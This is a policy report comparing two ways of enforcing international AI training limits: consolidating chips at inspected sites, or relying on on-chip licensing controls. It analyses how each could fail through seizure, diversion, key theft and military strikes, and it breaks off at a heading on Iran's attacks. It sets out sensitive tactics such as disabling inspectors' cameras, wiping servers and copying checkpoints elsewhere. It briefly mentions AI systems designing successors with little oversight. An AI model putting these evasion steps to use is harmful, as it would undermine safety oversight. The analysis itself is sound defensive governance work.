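# Seizing Concentrated AI Computing Sites versus Compromising On-Chip Controls: How Each Limit on AI Compute Could Fail

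## The two regimes and what counts as a breakout

An international limit on AI training would cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train a new AI model. Training sets the numbers inside a model by passing large quantities of data through it. Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. No such limit is in force, but researchers have drafted several, largely because they fear that AI much more capable than people would cause a catastrophe.

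The drafts rely on controlling the specialised chips used to train large models, which governments could do in two main ways. In a consolidated regime, they would gather the chips into a limited number of declared sites, where inspectors would monitor them. In an on-chip regime, they would leave the chips dispersed and rely on mechanisms inside them to report or restrict their use. A consolidated regime can fail if a government seizes a site on its own territory or quietly diverts chips from it, or if an enemy bombs the site. On-chip controls can fail if someone steals the keys that authorise the chips, breaks the firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's control processors) or alters the hardware.

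### Why the limits fall on chips

Making a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs draw enough power to be detectable, and that regulators can set thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already does this, with extra obligations for general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. But developers themselves report how much compute they used, and none of the jurisdictions Ansari surveyed has an independent technical means of checking.

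Few firms make the chips, which also helps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory used with them, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Undeclared chips are a problem for both regimes because inspectors cannot monitor them and most have no built-in licensing mechanism.

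A fixed cap on FLOP also becomes less restrictive over time. MIRI's researchers use a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If the trend continued, then after four years the cap would allow models with abilities that had originally required about eighty times as much computation as the cap permits. Their draft agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as training itself.

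### The consolidated regime

That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest description of a consolidated regime. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants development of superintelligence halted until it can proceed safely. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, it is the only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the inspections through its technical body.

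The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs advance written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. Further training on models that already exist when the agreement starts must stay below 10^23. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low as a buffer against better algorithms, and call their numbers guesses that negotiators should revise.

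A limit on training would be hard to check if anyone could own a large cluster without declaring it. So the draft also limits hardware, measured in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Any set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s must be kept at a declared site. Chips count as one set if they share a location, are joined by fast links, or work on a task together. The figure of 16 is based on how long training would take. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a low-precision format, so if half of those are useful, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second. At that rate they need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner of 16 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) could therefore reach the monitored band in about a week, but reaching the banned one would be impractical.

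Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find all larger clusters, bring them into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. At the sites, inspectors would check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If these checks don't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stay off.

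Under the draft's rules for consolidating chips, large data centres may stay where they are and in private hands, provided that they accept monitoring. Smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers do today.

Scher and colleagues argue that present chips are not secure enough for on-chip controls to replace moving and inspecting them. They regard consolidation as the only feasible option now, short of destroying the existing stock. A chip that reports its own location and activity is of little use if inspectors do not know where it is, because its owner can tamper with it or decline to install the reporting firmware. They think two to five more years of development might make it possible to monitor chips with confidence without centralising them, but it would then take more time to manufacture secure chips or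 retrofit old ones. Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a party persists in breaking the agreement; the version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It uses "destroy" instead of "disable".

The case is strong on location, because inspectors can count chips and put up cameras today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Checking what the chips compute is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Part of the disagreement comes from their assumption that verification must protect even military secrets, whereas the MIRI draft allows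 foreign inspectors in the building. But part of it is real, and the draft's remedy is to switch chips off. A consolidated regime might have to do this to many chips in its first years, because nobody could prove that they were doing something harmless.

### The on-chip regime

In an on-chip regime, the check happens inside the chip. The best-known sketch is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A hardened security module on each data-centre chip would confirm that the chip's firmware and software are valid and current, and that the chip holds an up-to-date operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews it. The module would block the chip if any of these conditions were not met. The chip could also send attestations, which are signed statements about its identity or software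 that a distant party can check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread the check over thousands of small blocks on the chip, and raises the possibility of requiring several parties to agree before a chip may run. For a treaty, this would mean a quorum, a minimum number of independent key holders who must sign, so that neither the United States nor China could license its own chips alone.

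No regime of this kind is in force. Many chips already have some of the necessary parts, and CNAS notes that similar mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off iPhones. But these parts mostly protect the owner against outsiders, whereas under a treaty they would have to hold against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and may have the help of a state laboratory. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could harden the technology in 18 months to four years. Ansari, who reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms, estimates that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread, and finds that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

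The closest legislation is the Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill would require some way of verifying where exported chips are, but the mechanism need not be inside the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that periodic on-site audits could satisfy the version a House committee passed in March. In mid-November the bill had not yet become law and was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, which the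 industry's own association had called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Even if the bill passes, it will not limit what anyone trains with the chips.

Computing sites under the on-chip regime may be dispersed, but each can still be very large. CNAS aims its mechanisms at data-centre chips, and O'Gara and colleagues have in mind developers who train on more than 100,000 H100s at a time. The same owner could run the same 100,000-chip building under either regime. Consolidation relies on inspectors and their instruments to prevent a forbidden training run, while on-chip control relies on a licence. A single stolen key could therefore unlock a very large cluster that is already wired together, and an army can surround a data centre whether or not its chips carry licences.

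The regimes are also compatible. The MIRI draft lists on-chip mechanisms, including remote deactivation, among the tools that inspectors may use at declared sites, while CNAS expects on-chip controls to need a record of who owns each chip and, in some settings, physical inspections. A real agreement would probably combine the two, but this report examines them separately to identify which component fails.

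### Breakout, denial and diversion

A breakout occurs when a party does training that an agreement forbids, using chips that the agreement covers. The party may be a government, a company or a thief, and need not have signed anything. Scher and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Their definition depends on motive, which outsiders cannot see, so their draft treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. Defining a breakout by how the chips are used gives nearly the same result without considering motive.

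Denial means that everyone loses the computing power, for example when a site is destroyed. Diversion means secretly removing chips from a declared site, or secretly using them there for undeclared work. Diversion may lead to a breakout, but it is not one in itself. A host (the government whose territory the chips are on) that smuggles 2,000 chips into a warehouse and leaves them in their crates has diverted them but has not broken out.

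If a host expels the inspectors and starts a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is a breakout. It is not diversion, because the host acts openly. Expelling the inspectors would breach the agreement but would not by itself be a breakout, since a government might expel them over a spying scandal and leave the machines idle. The two cases would look much alike from outside for a while.

If an enemy bombs the site, this is denial, because nobody can train on wrecked chips. An attacker with its own chips elsewhere may well gain an advantage, but it breaks out only if it uses them for forbidden training. Bombing could also be the response to a breakout already under way, in which case the episode counts as one breakout and one act of denial.

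The definitions don't cover a thief who unlocks chips but never runs them. No forbidden training has taken place, nobody has lost computing power, and nothing has left a declared site, so none of the three defined events has happened. Yet the controls have plainly failed, and the thief could start training tomorrow. Broadening "breakout" to include this case would count an unused stolen key the same as a finished model. It seems better to reserve the word for actual use and to measure separately how much time the thief would still need to reach a breakout.

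### Measuring a failure

That measure is the time to usable computing power, meaning the time from the first hostile act until a party has enough working chips, connected and free of control, for forbidden training. The thief who leaves the chips idle has already reached this point. Crossing the legal limit would be a poor endpoint for large clusters, because they cross it almost at once. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and even a run a hundred times larger would take them about twelve days. Most of any delay comes from obtaining working chips.

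Time to detection runs from the same act to when other parties learn of it. If they learn of a seizure or theft well before the chips are usable, they can bargain, impose sanctions or intervene, but if they learn afterwards, a model may already have been trained. Scher and colleagues concede that because their draft lets AI chips continue to exist, a country that decided to violate it might move too fast for anyone to react. If the world had instead scrapped its chips and chip factories, rebuilding from nothing might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the risk to keep the benefits of present AI.

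The last measure is the difficulty of restoration, or how hard it is to bring the chips back under the agreed limit after a failure. It includes the time and money needed and whether the party that broke the limit has to cooperate.

All three depend on who is attacking and how much they mind being caught. CNAS distinguishes three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues also adopt. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. An example might be a company that wants to train slightly more than its licence allows. In a covertly adversarial context, attackers spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught, like a state that diverts chips while professing compliance. In an openly adversarial context, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out, like the host that expels inspectors.

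Whether a chip is secure enough depends on whether the attacker is covert or open. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips, on which an attack leaves lasting marks, could suffice where inspectors visit from time to time, and Ansari thinks tamper-evidence is the right standard for a treaty. That standard is reasonable against a covert attacker, who fears leaving marks, but an open attacker has no reason to mind them. Scher and colleagues base their case for immediate consolidation on an estimate of two to five years. That estimate assumes covert attacks, so it can't be used to predict when chips could withstand a government that attacks openly.

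## Open seizure of a monitored site by its host government

A host that decided to break the agreement openly would already have most of what it needs. The site is on its territory, its police can enter, its grid supplies the electricity, and many of the staff are probably its citizens. Inspectors and cameras can report a seizure but can't prevent one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the methods in their draft for catching secret violations "do not prevent overt violations", so for those they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The protection that monitoring gives therefore depends on how long the host needs to start forbidden training at the site, and on whether outsiders can slow it down.

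### What the host would have to do

No monitored AI site exists yet, so none has been seized. The MIRI draft lists measures that inspectors could install at a site, which a host government would have to remove or defeat.

A host government would begin a seizure by removing the inspectors and disconnecting their cameras and measuring instruments, which police and technicians could do within hours. There is no technical barrier to this, but other governments would know almost at once that something was wrong. The host might gain a few days by blaming a fire or a security threat. This would be easiest at military sites, because the draft allows sensitive facilities to have fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring, and a failed sensor is easier to explain away than an expelled inspector.

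The host would then need control of the computers. Engineers run a large cluster through administrator accounts, which let them start jobs, change the network and replace software. The host would get these accounts the same day if the staff cooperated. If they refused, or if a foreign company ran the machines from abroad and cancelled the accounts, the host's own engineers would have to wipe the servers and install new software. Data-centre engineers know how to do this, but it could take days or weeks across tens of thousands of machines.

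Inspectors may also have restricted the chips, since the draft allows them to limit the speed of the links between chips, the rate of arithmetic and the numerical precision. Limits on the links matter most, because a large training run splits one model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the limit is a software setting, anyone with an administrator account can probably lift it. But if the inspectors had the fast cables and switches removed from the building, the host would have to find and install thousands of replacements. Removing them looks like an easy way to slow a seizure, provided that the site's permitted work doesn't need fast links and the host has no spares.

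Finally, the host would load its training code, its data and perhaps an existing model to build on, all of which it could prepare in advance. The draft does not restrict small clusters or small training runs, so researchers could test their code legally. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. However, researchers could not rehearse a run on thousands of chips, and some faults appear only at that scale. The host would also need to have kept a skilled team together while the agreement restricted the team's research, and any member could tell the inspectors. The draft offers asylum to such whistleblowers.

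A host might finish all this in days if it had prepared and its staff cooperated, but could need months if it acted on impulse and found accounts locked and cables missing. The difference comes mostly from preparation, which happens before the open seizure begins and which inspectors at the site would have difficulty detecting.

### When someone else takes the site

The company that operates a site has the accounts, the engineers and often the training code, so it could begin a forbidden run sooner than its government could. But the company has no police, and the government can cut off its electricity, so a company's breakout lasts only as long as the government tolerates it. A government that does so is also in breach, because the draft requires each government to stop forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction.

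Unlike the host government, an invading army may be unable to run the site after taking it by force. The power lines may run through enemy territory, the staff may have fled, and the defenders may have wrecked the machines before leaving. The army could carry chips home, but would then need somewhere to install them. The invasion would most likely deprive the host of the computing power without letting the invader use it.

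A faction within the state, such as a rebel general or a security service acting alone, might hold the building without controlling the power grid or having the engineers' loyalty. The legal government could cut the power or ask other countries for help, and intervening at its request would be much less like attacking a sovereign state. But sanctions against the country would put little pressure on a faction already fighting its government, and outsiders might lose days finding out who was in charge.

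Seizure by the host is harder to counter than any of these, and hardest when the host is the United States or China. Under the draft, those two countries are the initial members of the Executive Council, which needs consensus to find a violation or to act, so either could block a finding against itself. Governments are also to appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in emergencies, and both countries have a veto there. The draft does let any party act alone against a violation and answer to the Executive Council afterwards. In practice, then, if one of the two countries seized a site, the other would decide how to respond.

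### North Korea and Iraq

A government hosting a monitored data centre might openly expel the monitors, as North Korea did at its Yongbyon nuclear site in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had monitored a shut-down reactor and a plutonium plant there since 1994. On 12 December 2002 the government announced that it would restart the reactor and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. About ten days later North Korean technicians began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras themselves. The government ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on the 31st, 19 days after the announcement. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of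 its notice during an earlier dispute in 1993.

North Korea still had no new bomb. Its chemists first had to extract plutonium from some 8,000 used fuel rods, which it said they finished doing in mid-2003. Its first nuclear test came on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after the inspectors left. It may have had a working device well before then, so that period is only an upper limit on how long it took to build one. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences did not persuade North Korea to stop. Their draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over its chips or disable them under supervision. A state willing to expel inspectors would presumably ignore these requirements too.

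Iraq planned to use monitored material without expelling inspectors. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its government began a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research-reactor fuel. The IAEA inspected this fuel about twice a year. Iraq planned to remove the fuel between visits, extract the uranium and have a weapon by about April 1991. Inspectors found all the fuel in place in November 1990. Coalition bombing, which began on 17 January 1991, stopped the programme before Iraq had diverted any fuel, and the inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after the minister in charge defected. Continuous monitoring, which the MIRI draft requires, would close the gap between inspections that the plan depended on. A host with the same aim would then have to act openly or make the instruments give false readings.

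*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen inspections considerably, and that the strongest systems since then have had no known major failures. This record of detecting violations is encouraging about secret cheating but gives little reassurance about open seizure, since North Korea removed the inspectors openly.

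The comparison with AI is weakest on what happens after the inspectors leave. To turn used reactor fuel into a weapon, workers must dissolve it, separate out the plutonium, shape the metal and build a device around it. A data centre that has been serving customers already contains working chips, which could be switched to training a model without any comparable processing. The world had months to respond to North Korea in 2003 and did not stop it, and it would have much less time to respond to the seizure of a data centre.

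Some differences between chips and plutonium favour the outsiders. Plutonium keeps for thousands of years, fits in a small store and needs no supplier, whereas chips wear out and use large amounts of power in a building that everyone can find and an enemy could bomb. The stakes are less certain with chips. Governments know what a bomb does, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. That uncertainty could lead other governments either to act early out of caution or to wait.

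### The legal power to take over

A host government could overpower inspectors without a law, but it will want one so that engineers, power companies and banks obey. Most states already have several. Requisition takes the use of property for a time, nationalisation transfers ownership, and emergency powers let a government give orders without the usual procedure. Consolidating chips at monitored sites might add to these powers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather its chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. A government that had used this power to place chips under monitoring could try to use it again to remove them.

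Russia created a power to take over private data centres in about five weeks in late 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Yandex, Sber and VK. A decree of 2 November gave the owners of private data centres ten days to reserve a tenth of their space and capacity for the state, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). On 7 December President Putin authorised the government to take temporary control of data centres that had not complied. Meduza's *Putin clears the way for state takeovers of noncompliant data centers* (2026) adds that temporary control in Russia often leads to nationalisation.

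The decree's administrative details are close to what a seizure would need. The federal property agency takes over by default, though the president can have the government appoint someone else, and operators must hand over reserved capacity within a day once a government commission and the security service agree, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин разрешил временную передачу частных дата-центров государству* (2026). The state would also have few owners to deal with, since five companies control two-thirds of Russia's roughly 200 data centres (Cole, 2026, *Putin issues data center order after Ukrainian drone attacks*). However, the government wants the capacity to keep approved websites running when it restricts the internet, which is much easier than training a large model. The decree also only authorises takeovers, so it is not evidence of how well officials would run a site.

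Democracies take over companies too. Britain nationalised the Chinese-owned British Steel in July 2026, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026). The Dutch intervention in Nexperia, a maker of simple chips for cars and electronics owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, is more relevant here and went less smoothly. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked an emergency law that let it block the company's decisions, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. The government suspended its order that November, but the court's measures stayed in force. A year later court-appointed officials were still overseeing the company. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they were looking for buyers for a stake in it.

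Wingtech fought back in China. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) describes a Dongguan court order covering assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan and a freeze on Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. In November 2026, the Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

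Dutch authority extended to Nexperia's head office but not to its operations in China. Seizing a data centre would be easier because the chips, cables and cooling are all on one site. The owner's home country could freeze the host government's assets abroad, as the Chinese court froze Nexperia's, but this would not slow the data centre's computers.

### Who controls the Gulf data centres

The owner of AI chips may not control them when the chips are in one country and the company that runs them is from another. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four agreements that bring American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. G42 is an Emirati company aligned with its government, and HUMAIN belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The arrangements stood as follows in October 2025.

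| Agreement | Who runs the computers | Who holds the building | Security agreement specific to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE) | Microsoft runs the cloud | G42 | Yes, between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | American firms (expected) | G42 | None; governments still negotiating |
| Amazon–HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Amazon runs the cloud | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN (expected) | None disclosed |

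If the Emirati side seized the site covered by the Microsoft agreement, it could keep Microsoft's staff out of the building, but Microsoft could block its access to the software. Microsoft had considered what it called a vault within a vault, which would isolate the chips and the models both physically and in software. That would make the software lock more useful, but engineers in possession of the machines could still try to wipe and reinstall them. The contract provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, and a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. These are sensible ways to police a business partner, but if a government wanted the chips for a few months, the committee might not meet in time.

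Under the Nvidia–HUMAIN agreement, HUMAIN will operate the data centres itself, beginning with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so no foreign operator could cancel its accounts. The first phase of Stargate UAE is much larger, at around 100,000 chips. Under a preliminary deal with Washington, up to 500,000 chips a year might go to the Emirates, four-fifths of them for American firms operating there. Chavez expects the export licences to include American inspection rights, which would help reveal a seizure, though inspectors could not resist one.

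*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that a government's legal claim over a data centre becomes real control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and international agreements allow it. In Abu Dhabi, the US government has the cooperation of the American companies but no police to enforce its claim. That cooperation matters more than police while the site is running normally, but less once the host government is willing to break its contracts.

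### Could suppliers stop a seized site?

Outsiders might still have leverage after a host government seizes a site, because the host would need spare parts, software support and, eventually, new chips, which few countries can supply for themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, which leaves almost all other countries dependent on foreign companies and governments. If this argument is right, a seized site would soon deteriorate, and a host that understood this would not seize it.

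Control over software is the weakest of these forms of leverage. Drivers and training programs already on the machines keep working when the manufacturer stops sending updates. The site would miss fixes for faults and security holes, but these matter less if it has cut itself off from the internet to run one job. If the software must check in with the manufacturer or a cloud company before it will run, however, the host would have to replace it before using the machines.

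Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at only a few years, and their draft would limit production so that governments could replace old chips but not stockpile new ones. A host without its own chip industry would therefore lose the use of the site eventually, but not quickly. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and the host could replace none of them, a site that began with 100,000 would still have about 95,000 after six months. If three in ten failed each year, it would have about 84,000. These rates are only illustrations, and there is little public evidence on how a large cluster would fare without its suppliers. Failures of parts that a site has few of, such as cooling pumps, transformers and network switches, might cause trouble sooner, but engineers could strip some halls to keep others running, and a host that had planned ahead would have bought spares.

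Sanctions can begin within days and hurt a host's whole economy. A trading country like the Emirates has far more to lose from them than North Korea had in 2003, and so do the United States and China. The threat of sanctions therefore gives these countries a reason not to seize a site. But if a host decides that the model is worth the economic damage, sanctions won't stop it from using the machines. A host that expects the model to give it a decisive military or economic advantage may also expect the sanctions not to last.

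The main objection to relying on suppliers is that a breakout may be over before the loss of their supplies matters. A large cluster could pass the draft's limit within hours. Even if the host needed several attempts, it might need the site for only a few months, while a shortage of chips would take years to close it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He wants rapid challenges and graduated penalties, such as tighter inspection or the loss of market access. An open seizure gives warning early enough, but these penalties would probably take effect too late.

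The objection is weaker if developing dangerous AI takes years of experiments and several generations of chips. The host would then have to keep buying chips, and its suppliers could withhold them and wait. Nobody knows whether development would be that slow, and a regime built to prevent superintelligence can hardly rely on it. Suppliers also have the least leverage over the United States and China, which have most of the computing power.

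Scher and colleagues mention some faster restraints, which they leave out of their draft as going beyond minimal deterrence. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would disable them permanently. If a switch waits for a signal, the host can cut the connection before anyone sends it. The switches would also let either country destroy the other's computing power in an unrelated crisis. Cutting the connection wouldn't defeat an operating licence that several countries must renew, since the chips stop when no renewal arrives. But the host could keep running the chips until the current licence expired, so a year-long licence would be nearly useless against a breakout of a few months. Licences also make the site's safeguards depend on the security of the chips, which the host could attack without hurrying once it held the building.

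The parties could also put the most important sites in third countries, where other governments could confiscate or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement. The American or Chinese government would then have to send troops abroad to get its chips back. The third country could also seize the site, but it would probably depend more on foreign suppliers and be more exposed to sanctions than the United States or China.

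## Military strikes on concentrated AI data centres

If sanctions and shortages of parts would stop a seized site too slowly, other governments could bomb it. Gathering chips in a few known places makes that easier, which MIRI's researchers count in favour of consolidation. But it would also help an enemy cripple a country that was keeping to the agreement, and the enemy's own chips would remain intact. Both kinds of strike are denial rather than breakout, but only the first takes computing power from a government that is misusing it.

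No government has yet bombed a data centre to enforce a limit on AI. Iran bombed several in 2026 for ordinary wartime reasons, which gives some evidence about the damage such strikes do. The evidence about how well strikes enforce a limit comes from attacks on nuclear sites.

### Strikes as enforcement

Consolidation makes an enforcement strike easier mainly because the attacker would already have the register of chip locations. Without the register, the attacker would depend on its spies and satellites. *If Anyone Builds It* says that intelligence services can easily find a cluster of 100,000 H100s and can probably find one of 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Bombing the same number of chips would be close to impossible if they were spread across thousands of small clusters.

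The idea of enforcing a limit on AI with airstrikes predates the draft. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Scher and colleagues turn this into a legal procedure. Their draft agreement allows a party to act when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and should limit harm to civilians. The party must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. The other parties promise not to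 retaliate.

That promise is probably the weakest part of the procedure, because a government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to keep a promise to tolerate bombing. The safeguard against abuse is also weak. The Executive Council is supposed to review each strike, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself, so either could bomb a compliant rival's site and call it enforcement. The inspectors' records would be the best evidence against such a claim, which is one more reason to keep copies outside the host country.

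An attacker would also have to choose between destroying the chips and cutting off the electricity and cooling they constantly need. Wrecking the substation and the cooling plant could stop a training run quickly and kill fewer people than bombing the computer halls, but the chips would survive, and the host could move them or repair the site. If Anyone Builds It does not recommend keeping declared sites away from cities, partly on the expectation that attackers could shut down data centres without much collateral damage. That is plausible for an attack on the power supply, but less so for one meant to destroy 100,000 chips in a building near a city.

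Whether partial destruction is enough depends on the size of the run the attacker wants to prevent. Suppose a strike destroys 99 per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s. At the speed the draft assumes, the remaining 1,000 chips could still pass its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, so the strike would not enforce the legal limit. But a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken the whole site about twelve days, would now take more than three years. The strike would therefore gain the attacker a lot of time if dangerous models need runs of that size, but almost none if better algorithms have reduced the requirement to 10^24 FLOP.

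### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states might restrain one another without any agreement. In their account, a great power that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear for its survival and sabotage the rival's project. Each side, expecting this, would hold back. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might make countries police themselves.

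Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, divides the argument for deterrence into three steps, with the United States leading and China as the saboteur. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in Delaney's view). Second, China must delay American development by at least six months through sabotage (60 per cent, if the first step holds). Third, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent, if the first two hold). Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that the argument can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

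Much of the disagreement is about whether governments would act in time. AI development has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, and Delaney notes that a country could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step provoked a response. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of human-level AI may be neither sudden nor observable, and advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese project. Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that governments would have the foresight to act in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answers that security officials will understand the stakes, and that a project in which AI systems designed their own successors with little human oversight would alarm even a country's allies.

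The threat of a strike is more believable with an agreement that concentrates AI chips at declared sites than without one. If a host expels inspectors from a declared site, it has crossed a clear line at a known place and time, so other governments don't have to judge how close its researchers are to superintelligence. The attacker would still have to accept the consequences of a strike.

### Nuclear-armed hosts, buried sites and copied models

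A strike would have the worst consequences in a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, both have them. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and Delaney expects fear of retaliation to hold China back from missile strikes on American soil. AI data centres support the wider economy and the armed forces, so the country under attack might see a limited strike as the start of a larger war. Other governments could more easily threaten to bomb a seized site in a country without nuclear weapons, but such countries have few of the chips.

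Supporters of deterrence reply that an attacker could begin with a cyberattack or damage to a power line, and escalate to missiles only if the host carried on. This would show resolve and leave time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the reported American and Israeli Stuxnet operation, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 without starting a war. But gradual escalation takes time, and a large seized cluster could finish a forbidden run in days. Gradual escalation therefore suits a slow race between two countries better than the sudden seizure of a working site.

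A host could also put its chips underground or spread a training run over several sites. Delaney answers that computing power is still very centralised and that protecting it would take a country a lot of time and money, while its rivals might catch up. Rebuilding declared sites underground would take years, and inspectors would see the work. An agreement could forbid such rebuilding, but only if governments accepted that their most valuable computers would stay exposed to attack by all their other enemies.

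Copied models are harder to deal with because a strike on a data centre doesn't destroy copies stored elsewhere. The numbers that make up a large model fit on a few ordinary disks. Engineers also save a model at intervals during training so that they can resume after a fault, and the host could send each saved version to another site. If an attack came halfway through training, the host would lose the machines but could keep half the training. Once training was finished, the host would need only enough chips to use the model. Scher and colleagues say that governments must stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because once such systems exist, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

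Chips still matter at that stage, because a host with few chips can run only a few copies of the finished model. A late strike would reduce what the host could do with the model but could not undo the breakout.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

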